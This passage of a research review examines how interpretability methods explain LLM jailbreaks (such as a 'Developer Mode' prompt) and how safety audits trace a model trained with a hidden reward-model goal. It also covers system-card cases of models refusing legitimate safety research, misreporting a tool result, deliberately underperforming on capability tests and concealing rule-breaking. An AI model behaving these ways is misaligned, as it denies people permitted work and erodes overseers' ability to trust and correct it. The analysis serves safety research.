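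Kumar and Ahuja checked these predictions against the actual effects of 28,000 changes in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was about 0.81, and the largest errors came at layer 3, the earliest layer they tested.

The way LOCA matches the tokens of the two messages hardly matters, since the method worked just as well when the researchers paired them at random. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens of the refused request carry similar safety information. If so, a change at a particular word shows only that refusal becomes more likely when the model processes that word as it would process part of a refused prompt, and doesn't identify which word of the plain request the jailbreak obscured.

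### How many changes it takes

The researchers tested four chat models on the jailbreak dataset that Kirch and colleagues compiled. For each model, they took a held-out fifth of the data and kept the pairs in which the plain request failed and the jailbreak succeeded.

| Model | Eligible pairs | Average number of changes | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | 6 to 8 | Early |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438 (140 evaluated) | 9 | 36 onwards |
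| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | 12 | Around 10 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 222 | 10 | 22 |

They evaluated only 140 of the Gemma 3 pairs to save computation. The caption to their main results gives the number of requests as 50, so it is unclear exactly how many prompts the Llama and Gemma 3 averages cover.

The researchers allowed at most 20 changes and recorded 20 whenever the refusal didn't return, so an average can include failures. If a tenth of the prompts failed, an average of 6 would mean the rest needed about 4.4 changes on average. In Llama, the averages include no failures from layer 7 onward, where LOCA restored the refusal on every prompt.

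For comparison, Kumar and Ahuja adapted two earlier methods for finding features that influence refusal. Both average a concept's estimated effect over all tokens and choose all their changes at once. They usually failed to restore refusal even with 20 changes. The main measures gave LOCA some advantage because they score how close the first output token is to the refusal, which LOCA uses to choose its changes. But LOCA also did better when an automatic grader judged full responses to 50 Llama prompts.

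On Gemma 2, LOCA also outperformed a version of itself that scored each token separately but never recomputed the scores. Recomputing helps because one change can alter the effect of the next, which is also a reason to be careful with lists of important features when each feature was scored in isolation.

### Which jailbreaks the averages describe

A pair enters the sample only if the jailbreak worked, so the attack types that succeed most often on a model dominate its results. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that their sample doesn't cover the types evenly. Sampling this way is reasonable for a study of why successful jailbreaks succeed, but a few effective types could account for most of the average. The difference between Llama's six changes and Gemma 3's nine may also be partly due to a different mixture of attacks.

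The first output token is an imperfect sign of refusal. On 10% of eligible Llama pairs and 5.5% of Gemma 2 pairs, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word. In one example, the jailbreak asks for an ordinary response followed by an unrestricted one, so the model refuses and then complies. LOCA has almost nothing to correct here because the first tokens already match. These cases are concentrated in a few attack types, which LOCA would systematically fail to explain. It would also miss much of Haiku's acronym jailbreak, where the chance of refusing kept changing during the response.

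### One jailbreak, two explanations

At the end of the paper, the researchers examine in detail the explanation for one jailbreak, which tells Llama to operate in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asks how to acquire firearms illegally. They apply LOCA at layer 11, in the middle of the model, and at layer 3.

| Layer | Token changed | What the concept responds to | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
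| 11 | "assistant", after the user's message | The same token after harmful requests | +1.50 |
| 11 | A closing bracket with a full stop | Requests to write code | −1.48 |
| 3 | "fabric", from "fabricating" | Generic text, with no clear pattern | −0.79 |
| 3 | "assistant", after the user's message | Newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 |
| 3 | The same closing bracket with a full stop | Full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 |
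| 3 | Another full stop | Full stops in text about chemical companies | −1.20 |
| 3 | The marker that ends the user's message | Harmless questions | +0.70 |

A sensible interpretation of the two changes at layer 11 is that the jailbreak weakened a signal for harmful requests, and that its talk of a developer mode made the prompt resemble an ordinary coding request.

The five changes at layer 3 are much harder to interpret. The prompt tells the model to fabricate an answer when it doesn't know one, and Kumar and Ahuja take the first change as evidence that the model considered this harmless. But the concept involved has no clear pattern, so little supports that reading. The last change strengthens a concept for harmless questions, so one would expect it to make refusal less likely, yet it restores the refusal. The researchers think they probably misinterpreted that concept.

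Both tokens from the layer 11 explanation appear again at layer 3, but with apparently unrelated concepts. Each layer has its own sparse autoencoder, so the concepts can't be matched directly. Even for a single prompt, then, the number of changes and their meaning depend on the layer. Explanations of different prompts can be compared only if they come from the same layer.

A LOCA explanation is also only one set of changes sufficient to restore refusal. LOCA takes the best change at each step, so a different first choice could lead to another set that works equally well. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched prompt by prompt in two models for small sets of features that refusal depends on, and found that some of these features are redundant. Two jailbreaks with different explanations may therefore have the same mechanism, much as repeated circuit searches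 on one task return different connections.

### Whether the explanations differ

Kumar and Ahuja explained each jailbreak separately because different jailbreaks might act on different concepts. They report how much the number of changes varies, but not how many explanations share a concept.

The researchers compare the content of explanations across prompts only by looking at which tokens LOCA changed. At layer 3 of Llama, most of these were in the user's message. By layer 15, LOCA had shifted towards the markers after the message and changed almost only punctuation, which the researchers define to include those markers. This shift is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the end of the whole input reflects whether the model will refuse. But two explanations can change the same token along unrelated concepts, so similar positions are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

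Counting how many explanations each concept appears in would have been easy. Each explanation is a list of tokens and concepts, and 225 lists make 25,200 pairs to compare. LOCA takes about seven seconds per prompt. The researchers report that interpreting the concepts in early layers was slow and prone to error, but counting concepts doesn't require interpreting them.

### Pairing an attack with a harmless prompt

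Any explanation that compares two prompts depends on the choice of the second. LOCA pairs a jailbreak with a refused version of the same request, so the prompts differ mainly in the attack. Wagle and colleagues built paired attribution graphs for Llama-2-7B-chat, matching each attack with a harmless prompt that the model should answer. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks about cooking techniques, and the attack moves from cooking to chemistry to explosives. These prompts differ in topic as well as harm, and either difference could change the graph.

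Only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded. The researchers matched the features in each pair of graphs and computed four measures of how the attack had changed the graph. Only one measure, path rerouting, correlated significantly with success, with a correlation of 0.461 (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.722). Path rerouting is the average relative change in the 20 strongest paths of the harmless prompt's graph.

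This result is fragile. The main analysis covers only layers 0 to 5 of the model's 32. When Wagle and colleagues extended the graphs to layer 15, the correlation fell to 0.213 and was no longer significant. The two versions of the rerouting score were also unrelated across the 30 pairs (a correlation of −0.06). The researchers blame poor transcoders in the added layers and maintain that the early-layer result stands. But they report that the transcoder for layer 3 explains only 21% of the variance in what it should reproduce, and the one for layer 5 only 44%, so the early graphs aren't reliable enough to support that defence.

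All four successful attacks led the model step by step from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Direct attempts, such as assigning a persona or telling the model to ignore its instructions, all failed. Among the 11 prompts that changed topic this way, the four successes had the four highest rerouting scores. This result is suggestive, but it covers only one kind of jailbreak, and the researchers moved one of the successes into the group by hand after their keyword rules had put it elsewhere.

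Also, one of the four attacks may not have succeeded. The response to the cooking prompt begins "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which sounds like the start of a refusal, although Wagle and colleagues report that technical content follows. With only four reported successes, one wrong label would remove a quarter of them.

The researchers then ran the same analysis on 500 more pairs, in which the harmless prompt and the attack had unrelated topics. The attack succeeded in 42 of them, but the rerouting score was zero for every pair because the two graphs shared no paths to compare. The same jailbreak could therefore get a high score, a low score or no usable score, depending on the harmless prompt it is paired with.

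Finally, the researchers switched off the three features that each of the four successful attacks had activated most, but this never restored the refusal. They conclude that successful attacks spread their effects over many features, but their choice of features may also explain the failure. Features that appear when the topic changes to explosives may represent only explosives, in which case removing them wouldn't make the model more likely to refuse. Wagle and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly active feature may have little effect on the output. LOCA, by contrast, chooses changes by their estimated effect on the output, which probably helps explain why it needs so few.

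### One jailbreak in more than 150 wordings

Comparing graphs also requires the same units across prompts, but researchers usually group features by hand, one prompt at a time. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping, producing one set of groups for a whole collection of prompts. It uses individual MLP neurons instead of transcoder features.

For each neuron on each prompt, the researchers record how much every input token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely output token. Two neurons go into the same group if they are similar in both respects, averaged over the prompts where both appear. A language model then writes descriptions of each group. A second model predicts the group's measurements from each description, and the researchers keep the description that gives the most accurate predictions.

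On the Dallas question, these descriptions did about as well as a human expert's at predicting which inputs activate a group (average scores of 0.77 and 0.78) and better at predicting a group's effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" in Llama 3.1 8B from 96.5% to 52.7%.

Arora and colleagues then studied a jailbreak that leads the same model to give harmful medical advice. In the prompt, a user in a hurry has forgotten which of several pills to take next and complains about the model's earlier "ridiculous" advice. An earlier study had produced more than 150 variants of this prompt, with success rates from 0% to 88.5%. The researchers traced every variant and sorted the neurons into 20 groups, a number they chose by hand. They measured how each group's contribution correlated with the success rate across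 the variants.

They also intervened on the groups by switching one off or doubling its activations, but only on the original prompt. They generated 50 responses for each intervention and had a language model judge them. Without intervention, 28% of the responses gave harmful advice. The table shows four of the groups.

| Group's label | Correlation with success across variants | Harmful responses, group switched off | Harmful responses, group doubled |
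|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Advice safety refusal | +0.74 | 46% | 42% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |

For the first two groups, the correlation across many variants agrees with the interventions. The group that responds to "pills" protects against harmful advice, and the group that responds to "ridiculous" encourages it. Together, the two kinds of evidence support this account better than either could alone.

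The other two groups show why both kinds of evidence are necessary, since the correlations alone would have been misleading about each. "Advice safety refusal" has the highest correlation of all 20 groups, yet harmful advice became more common whether the researchers switched the group off or doubled it. "Medication safety deflection" contributes more on the variants that fail, which suggests it protects the model, but switching it off eliminated harmful advice.

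Harmful advice also became more common after 30 of the 40 interventions. Some of these increases are small enough to be chance, but the pattern suggests that disturbing the model in almost any way tends to make its advice on this prompt worse. An increase is therefore weaker evidence about a particular group than a decrease.

The results come from variants of a single jailbreak. They show how much a group's contribution changes with the wording, but not whether other jailbreaks use the same groups. Repeating the interventions on a random sample of the variants would be useful, because the original prompt may not be typical and nobody has checked whether "pills safety redirect" protects the model on the other variants.

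### What comparison adds

Explaining hundreds of jailbreaks avoids much of the selection bias in published case studies and lets researchers report how often the method fails. The Llama results suggest that a handful of changes is usually enough to restore the refusal for successful attacks in this dataset, which no single trace could show.

That claim concerns the size of the explanations, which reveals little about their content. Suppose all 225 explanations strengthen the same harmful-request concept in one model, while no concept appears in more than three in another. Explanations could still average six changes in both models. A developer might counter most of the attacks on the first model by strengthening one signal, but a fix for one attack on the second would do little about the others. Without comparing the explanations, nobody could tell these models apart, and each explanation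 would be evidence only about its own prompt.

Counting the concepts that two explanations share would be a good start, but feature splitting would make the explanations look less similar than they are. A transfer test would help with this. Researchers could take the concepts that LOCA changed for one jailbreak, make the corresponding changes on another, and see whether the model refuses. They could compare the results for jailbreaks of the same attack type, jailbreaks of different types, and reworded versions of the same jailbreak.

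If different attack types share only a late step, changes should rarely transfer between types at layer 3 of Llama but often at layer 15.

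## Single transcripts examined in safety audits

Safety auditors try to determine whether a model has a dangerous tendency, such as pursuing a goal it hides from users. They can trace a transcript in which the model behaved oddly, but they need a conclusion about everything the model might do. The best-documented case is a model that researchers deliberately gave a hidden goal.

### A feature active in every conversation

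A separate team, Marks and colleagues (2025), trained the model that recommended chocolate for soup. They started with invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models. They then trained the model to act on some of those biases and penalised it for mentioning them, so it hid its motives when asked. The model also increasingly acted on other biases that they had held back as a test, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general.

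Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining text, which included the invented documents but no conversations. One feature responded almost exclusively to passages about the study and its biases. The team then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each formatted once as a conversation between a human and an assistant and once as plain text. The feature was active on all 100 conversations. It was active on only one of the plain-text versions, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems.

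Five other features seemed related to the biases. They were active on 100%, 19%, 68%, 92% and 100% of the conversations, and on at most 3% of the plain versions.

A count like this takes a few hundred short runs and no attribution graphs, yet it tests scope in a way that a handful of traces can't. If the 100 conversations were a random sample of short conversations, we could be 95% confident that the main feature is active in at least 97% of all such conversations. The plain versions are just as important, because a feature that responded to any text would also have been active in all 100. But a feature can be active in every conversation and affect few of the answers, so the team traced three biased behaviours to see what it did.

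### Three behaviours and one apparent cause

The team suppressed the bias features in each case, with these results:

| Behaviour | Did the model train on it? | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the task after a requested poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same question | Yes, in political discussions | 56% | 0% |
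| Naming chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The percentages for the law-school question come from 50 sampled responses, so 6% is three responses and is compatible with a true rate of 1% to 17%. The team reports that the model adds the rhyme about 85% of the time in ordinary sampling, but doesn't explain why the starting rate in the suppression test was lower.

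The graphs for the rhyme and the law-school question look alike. In both, features for the conversation format activate the bias features, which combine with features for poetry or law. Together they activate features for adding something to a finished answer, such as "And now" or "by the way". In the law graph they also activate features for reporting emergencies and for voting, which fits the two kinds of remark the model makes.

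In the chocolate graph, by contrast, most of the influence comes from recipe features that don't depend on the bias features. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer, probably because "vegetables" was a close competitor. An auditor who had run only the suppression tests would have seen the same result three times and reasonably inferred one mechanism, even though the goal explains most of the rhymes but only a small part of the chocolate answer.

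This difference matters for repairing the model. Removing the bias features would probably stop most of the rhymes, but the model might still recommend chocolate where chocolate's lead over other ingredients was larger.

If the chocolate habit came from direct training, as Lindsey and colleagues infer, that would explain why the rhyme, which the model never practised, depends more on the bias features. This explanation fits the voting advice less well, because the model was trained to give that advice but stopped entirely when the team suppressed the features. Perhaps the training on political discussions created a habit that a question about law schools doesn't trigger. Three graphs are too few to tell, and nobody has traced a sample of the model's other biases.

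### Transcripts in Anthropic's system cards

Developers often release a new model with a system card, a document that reports the model's capabilities and safety tests. System cards rarely include studies of a model's internals on individual transcripts. The most detailed of these studies are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and most of them list the features active on a transcript instead of tracing a graph.

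| Behaviour studied | How Anthropic picked the transcript | What else it checked | Scope it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 ignores alarming search results | An automated audit flagged it | A random subset of training transcripts, with no rate given | The model has learned not to mention suspected prompt injections |
| Opus 4.6 misreports a tool's result | One example of a pattern from an automated audit | No other graph reported | No evidence that it extends to other kinds of deception |
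| An early Opus 4.6 answers English prompts in another language | It had switched language | Five transcripts in all, one per language | The model represents the user's presumed language early in these transcripts |
| Opus 4.6 refuses to help with safety research | Anthropic calls it representative | No count reported | The model classifies such requests as harmful |

The misreported result is the clearest use of an attribution graph. A tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features for bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive. In the graph, the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that result outweighed the tool's output. Features for deception and error became active only after the model had written the wrong report.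 Anthropic concludes that the model didn't set out to deceive but afterwards internally represented its own statement as misleading.

A list of active features had made this transcript look worse than it was, and the graph changed that interpretation. But the audit had found a pattern of the model replacing surprising results with expected ones, and the benign explanation applies only if the model had already computed the answer. If the model replaced a surprising fact from a tool that it couldn't have computed itself, some other mechanism would have to be responsible. Anthropic also reports no intervention to confirm the graph.

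The Opus 4.5 study did more to measure how widely its finding applied. In the audit, an AI agent supplied invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and answered the user from what it already knew. A feature for prompt injections (instructions or false information planted to manipulate a model) was active on the search results, and a feature for ignoring prompt injections was active before the answer. Anthropic describes a third active feature as representing holding back one's true thoughts. Anthropic then checked these features on a random subset of training transcripts and found the same pattern in "a number of transcripts", including one where the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals.

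This design is sensible because it draws a hypothesis from one transcript and tests it on a random sample. Anthropic gives neither the size of the sample nor the number of matches, so readers learn that the pattern recurs but not how often.

In the refusal that Anthropic examined, a user had asked Opus 4.6 to disguise test prompts so that a model couldn't tell it was being tested. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the request, before the model began its answer, much as harmful-request features were in Haiku's refusals. This supports Anthropic's view that the model mistook legitimate research for something harmful. But the claim covers such refusals in general, and Anthropic shows the features for only one. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of the requests in this evaluation. Anthropic could have tested the general claim on the prompts it already had by comparing how often the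 same features were active on refused and answered requests.

The language study has a similar gap. In all five transcripts, the model represented the language it would switch to well before it switched. But Anthropic reports no transcripts in which the model might have guessed that the user was foreign and still answered in English. So the model may often make this guess without switching, and the switch may depend on something else.

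Anthropic does give a rate for another set of features, which respond to signs that the model is being tested. They were active for genuine reasons on about 1 in 1,000 training transcripts of Opus 4.6. That figure doesn't measure whether the features changed the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a fuller count for another question, whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. Another model graded 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher read the twenty that scored above a threshold. One showed genuine signs of deliberate underperformance. In that transcript, the model had found the correct answers but chose a less accurate submission that would look less suspicious. This evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic treats as possibly but not certainly trustworthy, and not from its internal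 activations.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion were active in a few episodes in which early versions of the model broke rules or hid what they had done. Such episodes were very rare. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial guide to the card, describes an Anthropic pipeline that flags training transcripts whose feature activations are in the top 1%. Those transcripts are good places to look for trouble, but finding the same features active in them is no further evidence of it, because the pipeline chose them for those activations.

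### When an audit finds something

One trace can show that a problem exists, just as one poem can show that the model Haiku plans its rhymes. If nobody had known about the hidden goal, a single graph containing the bias features could have been enough to start an investigation.

An active feature linked to bad behaviour doesn't by itself show that the model is misbehaving, though. In Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that a feature for fraud and deception was often active when a user asked the model to play a human character, even in harmless training exercises for call-centre staff. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been considering whether the roleplay was deceptive, but can't rule out that the model regarded it as deceptive. In the case of the misreported tool result, features for deception were active although the graph showed a more innocent cause for the mistake. Auditors therefore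 need a graph or an intervention to show what an active feature does, which is feasible because they have a specific transcript to study.

### When an audit finds nothing

Lindsey and colleagues think that their methods might "get lucky" and catch some problems, but that there is a very significant chance of missing the important computation. If developers used the methods in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), finding no problem would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

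How modest depends on the chance that the audit would find a problem if there were one. Call this chance $d$, and let $\pi$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model is dangerous. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)}$$

Starting from an invented 10%, a clean result has these effects:

| Chance of finding a real problem | Probability that the model is dangerous after a clean result |
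|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

Nobody has measured $d$ for attribution graphs. The team found about a quarter of its graphs satisfying, which is a different quantity from $d$ but gives no reason to expect $d$ to be high. On these numbers, "very modest" seems right.

Tracing more prompts reduces the risk of missing a mechanism that operates in few prompts, which even a random sample often misses. But every graph from the same transcoder has the same blind spots, such as the formation of attention patterns. If there is a 50% chance that the dangerous computation lies in one of these blind spots, $d$ can't exceed 50% however many prompts the auditors trace, and the probability in the example can't fall below 5.3%.

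The judgement is probably too pessimistic for goals that are always active. The bias feature was active in every conversation the team tested, so almost any traced conversation could have revealed it. A clean result would be fairly good evidence against another goal of that kind, if the transcoder had a feature for it and the auditors recognised it. Both conditions were easier to meet here than usual, because the transcoder's training text included the invented documents and the team knew what Marks and colleagues had done to the model. A goal that becomes active only in rare circumstances would be much harder to find, and a dangerous model might well have one.

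Behavioural tests have the same asymmetry. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. It warned that the model might still sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when confident it wouldn't be caught. Apollo Research, which tests models for misalignment, also found nothing egregious in early versions, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo declined to count its results as evidence either way.

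A behavioural test that finds no problems is more informative about ordinary use when the sample is large. Anthropic re-ran 9,000 randomly chosen past coding requests with Opus 4.6 and flagged no sabotage. If the checks would have caught every case, the true rate on such requests is below about 1 in 3,000, with 95% confidence. No one has traced transcripts on a similar scale, and the result is still weak evidence about whether a model would behave differently when it has an unusual opportunity.

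Events outside an audit can also undo some of the reassurance it gave. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties and repeated an assessment that another model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk. By September, the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cited "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

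Auditors could estimate $d$ by training several models with different hidden goals, mixing them with ordinary models, and asking people who don't know which are which to look for the goals by tracing. The share of goals they found would be an estimate of $d$ for planted goals, although goals that arise by accident in training may be harder to find.

Finding no sign of a behaviour is also stronger evidence when the question is narrow and the detector is known to work. When Opus 4.6 refused to disguise the test prompts, it claimed that doing so would undermine safety evaluations, which made little sense because the aim was to improve them. Anthropic checked whether this was a false excuse and found no active features for concealment or false excuses at that point, except those the request had already activated. Deception features did become active when the same model misreported the tool's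 result, so their absence here is some evidence that the model was not making a false excuse, though only in this refusal.

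## How to sample prompts and report variation

Anthropic's check of one refusal can't show how often Opus 4.6 makes a false excuse. Measuring that would require drawing a sample of refusals, examining each one and counting the false excuses. Psychologists also test a few examples and then write about a whole category. They have argued about this problem for decades, and most of what they learned applies to traced prompts.

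### Why prompts are a random factor

Suppose a brain region reacts more to three nouns, such as "chair", than to three verbs, such as "pay". Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, point out that a researcher could report this as a finding about those six words or about nouns and verbs in general. Nearly everyone would prefer the general claim, but it treats the six words as a sample, so the statistics have to allow for the possibility that other nouns and verbs would have behaved differently.

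Statisticians call a factor fixed if the study includes every case the claim is about, and random if the cases are a sample from a larger set. Psychologists routinely treat their participants as random, but they often treat their words or pictures as fixed and still generalise beyond them. Clark (1973) named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the criticism to other things researchers mean to generalise over, such as tasks and research sites.

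Ignoring variation between stimuli can inflate test statistics and false-positive rates. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that two common tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed several brain-imaging datasets with a model that treats stimuli as random. In most of them, the standard analysis had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%.

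Adding participants without adding stimuli makes the standard analysis more misleading, because its estimates become more precise but still describe the same few stimuli. In Westfall and colleagues' simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, allowing for those differences reduced the standardised effect by 17% when 16 participants saw 64 stimuli, and by 67% when 64 participants saw 16 stimuli.

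In a study of one language model, the model corresponds to the participants and the prompts to the stimuli. If the claim is only about that model, the model isn't a sample of anything, and nearly all the uncertainty about generalising comes from the prompts. Sampling more responses to the same prompt is like recruiting more participants for the same six words. If a researcher measures something on $n$ prompts with $r$ responses to each, the variance of the average is

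$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{response}}^2}{nr}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_{\text{response}}^2$ is the variance between responses to one prompt. Suppose both are 1 and the researcher can afford 500 responses. With 5 prompts and 100 responses each, the standard error is about 0.45. With 50 prompts and 10 responses each, it is about 0.15. Someone who had used 5 prompts but treated the 500 responses as independent would calculate about 0.06, which is seven times too small.

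Treating a prompt as fixed is fine when the claim is only about that prompt, as when an auditor explains why a model misreported one tool result. To make a claim about misreported tool results in general, the auditor needs a sample of them.

### Naming the class and listing its members

The researcher first has to say which prompts the claim is about. "Jailbreaks" is too vague, because nobody has a complete list and attackers keep inventing new ones. "English-language attempts in a named dataset that got this model to give harmful instructions, according to a named grader" is narrow, but it lets the researcher sample prompts at random and readers judge how far the result extends.

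The sampling frame is the list of prompts from which the researcher draws a sample. For refusals it might be the 440 instructions in SORRY-Bench, and for jailbreaks the about 10,500 attempts that Kirch and colleagues generated. A developer could use logged conversations, which are closer to real use. Each source limits the conclusions in a different way. For example, SORRY-Bench has equal numbers of prompts in every category of harm, so an average over it doesn't describe the mix of requests that users send.

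For each prompt in the frame, the researcher should record four properties that earlier studies have linked to differences in mechanism or in results:

- the attack type, if there is one;
- the category of harm;
- the template, meaning the shared wording from which someone generated the prompt;
- the outcome, meaning whether the model refused or complied.

Researchers who study jailbreaks tend to trace only successful attempts, so it is easy to neglect outcome when sampling prompts. A sampling frame that includes failed attempts lets them check whether a mechanism is more common in successes. If a mechanism appears in 80% of successful role-play attempts and 75% of failed ones, its presence does little to explain why some succeed.

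The researcher can then divide the frame into groups, called strata, and draw prompts at random within each one. This guarantees that small groups appear in the sample. Stratifying by every property at once is impractical, since four attack types, ten harm categories and two outcomes make 80 strata, and a sample of 80 traced prompts would have only one in each. A better approach is to stratify by the one or two properties that seem most likely to separate prompts with different mechanisms, and leave the others to random sampling.

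Wu and colleagues ran a separate circuit search for each template, which works when there are few templates. A claim about jailbreaks in any wording covers too many templates to search individually, so the researcher should draw a random sample of templates and then draw prompts from each.

Researchers should sample the prompts before anyone sees a graph, and they shouldn't replace a prompt because its graph is unreadable or dull. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, a paper on spoken-word research, includes the choice of test items from a larger pool among the decisions that can produce a false positive, often unintentionally. Swapping a prompt for one with a clearer graph can do the same.

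### A stratified estimate

In an invented example, a team wants to know how often jailbreaks work by keeping a model's harmful-request features inactive. It divides the successful jailbreaks in its sampling frame into four families, draws 20 from each and traces all 80. Each family's weight is its share of the frame.

| Attack family | Weight | Mechanism seen | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
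| Role-play | 0.4 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| Persuasion | 0.3 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| Poetry | 0.2 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6% to 44% |
| Optimised suffix | 0.1 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 14% (one-sided) |

The mechanism appeared in 32 of the 80 prompts, or 40%. This figure is misleading as an estimate for the class, because the team traced as many suffixes as role-plays although role-plays are four times as common. The weighted estimate corrects for that:

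$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h \hat{p}_h = 0.4(0.9) + 0.3(0.5) + 0.2(0.2) + 0.1(0) = 0.55$$

where $W_h$ is the weight of family $h$ and $\hat{p}_h$ is the share of its traced prompts that show the mechanism. With $n_h$ prompts from each family, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2 \, \frac{\hat{p}_h(1-\hat{p}_h)}{n_h}} \approx 0.047$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 64%. This formula assigns no uncertainty to the suffix family, because the team never saw the mechanism there. The true rate could be as high as 14%, by the same reasoning that gives a lower bound from an unbroken run of successes, but with a weight of 0.1 that would add at most 1.4 points to the total.

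The 55% depends on the weights as much as on the graphs. If another developer sees the same attacks in the reverse proportions, with suffixes at 0.4 and role-plays at 0.1, the same 80 graphs give 25%. A paper should therefore report the share for each family, so that readers can apply their own weights. These shares are also more informative, because 55% roughly describes only the persuasion family.

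The team could have drawn 32, 24, 16 and 8 prompts instead, in proportion to the weights. That would have narrowed the overall interval from about 9 points either side to about 8. But the suffix family would have had only 8 prompts, and even if none of them showed the mechanism, its true rate in that family could be as high as 31%. Equal numbers are usually better for comparing families, and proportional numbers for estimating a single overall figure.

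### Graphs that nobody can read

So far the example assumes that the team could read every graph. Suppose instead that it drew 320 prompts, 80 from each family, and could read only 20 graphs in each, which is about the rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported. The other 240 prompts still belong to the sample, and the mechanism may operate in none of them or in all of them. The unweighted share therefore lies somewhere between

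$$\frac{32}{320} = 10\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{32 + 240}{320} = 85\%$$

With the weights, the range is 14% to 89%. Sampling error comes on top of this.

The range is always as wide as the share of prompts with unreadable graphs, here 75 points, and sampling more prompts doesn't narrow it. A team that reports only the 55% from its readable graphs assumes that the model uses the mechanism just as often on the other prompts. This may be true, but Haiku's refusal of "B O M B" is a reason to doubt it.

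A second method can narrow the range considerably. The team could take 40 of the 240 unreadable prompts at random, force the harmful-request features on, and check whether the model refuses. This tests the hypothesis without a readable graph, although it measures something slightly different. If the model refuses on 10 of the 40, the estimate for all 240 is 60, and the unweighted share becomes $(32 + 60)/320$, or about 29%. The 40 prompts have to be random, because picking the most promising ones would bring back the original bias.

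### Prompts that share a template

Researchers often generate hundreds of prompts by filling a few templates with different requests. These prompts tend to behave alike, so each one adds less information than an independent prompt would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts per template, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two prompts from the same template in whether the mechanism operates. $\rho$ is 0 if the template makes no difference and 1 if prompts from the same template always agree. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

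Suppose a researcher traces 20 prompts from each of 10 templates, and $\rho$, the correlation between prompts from the same template, is 0.5. This is roughly what happens if the mechanism appears in 85% of the prompts from half of the templates and 15% from the rest. The design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.5 = 10.5$, so the 200 prompts give about as much information as 19 independent prompts. If the mechanism appears in half of the 200 prompts, the 95% interval is about 22 points either side of 50%, compared with about 7 if the prompts are treated as independent.

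More prompts from the same templates would hardly help. With 10 templates and a within-template correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20. At the same correlation, tracing 200 prompts from 40 templates would give an effective sample size of about 67. If the templates for a task divide cleanly into groups with separate circuits, as Wu and colleagues found for verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, $\rho$ may be close to 1, and the effective sample size would then be close to the number of templates.

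The interval in the jailbreak example needs the same correction. If the 20 prompts in each family came from only two templates, again with a correlation of 0.5, the interval would widen from 46–64% to about 34–76%.

### Tracing with repeats

After choosing the prompts, the researcher needs to know how much a trace would change if it were repeated. Méloux and colleagues expect the instability they measured to affect any method that averages scores over prompts and then selects components. Keeping the raw scores for every prompt is therefore worthwhile, because it lets readers see whether two circuits differ because scores changed a lot or because several fell just either side of a threshold.

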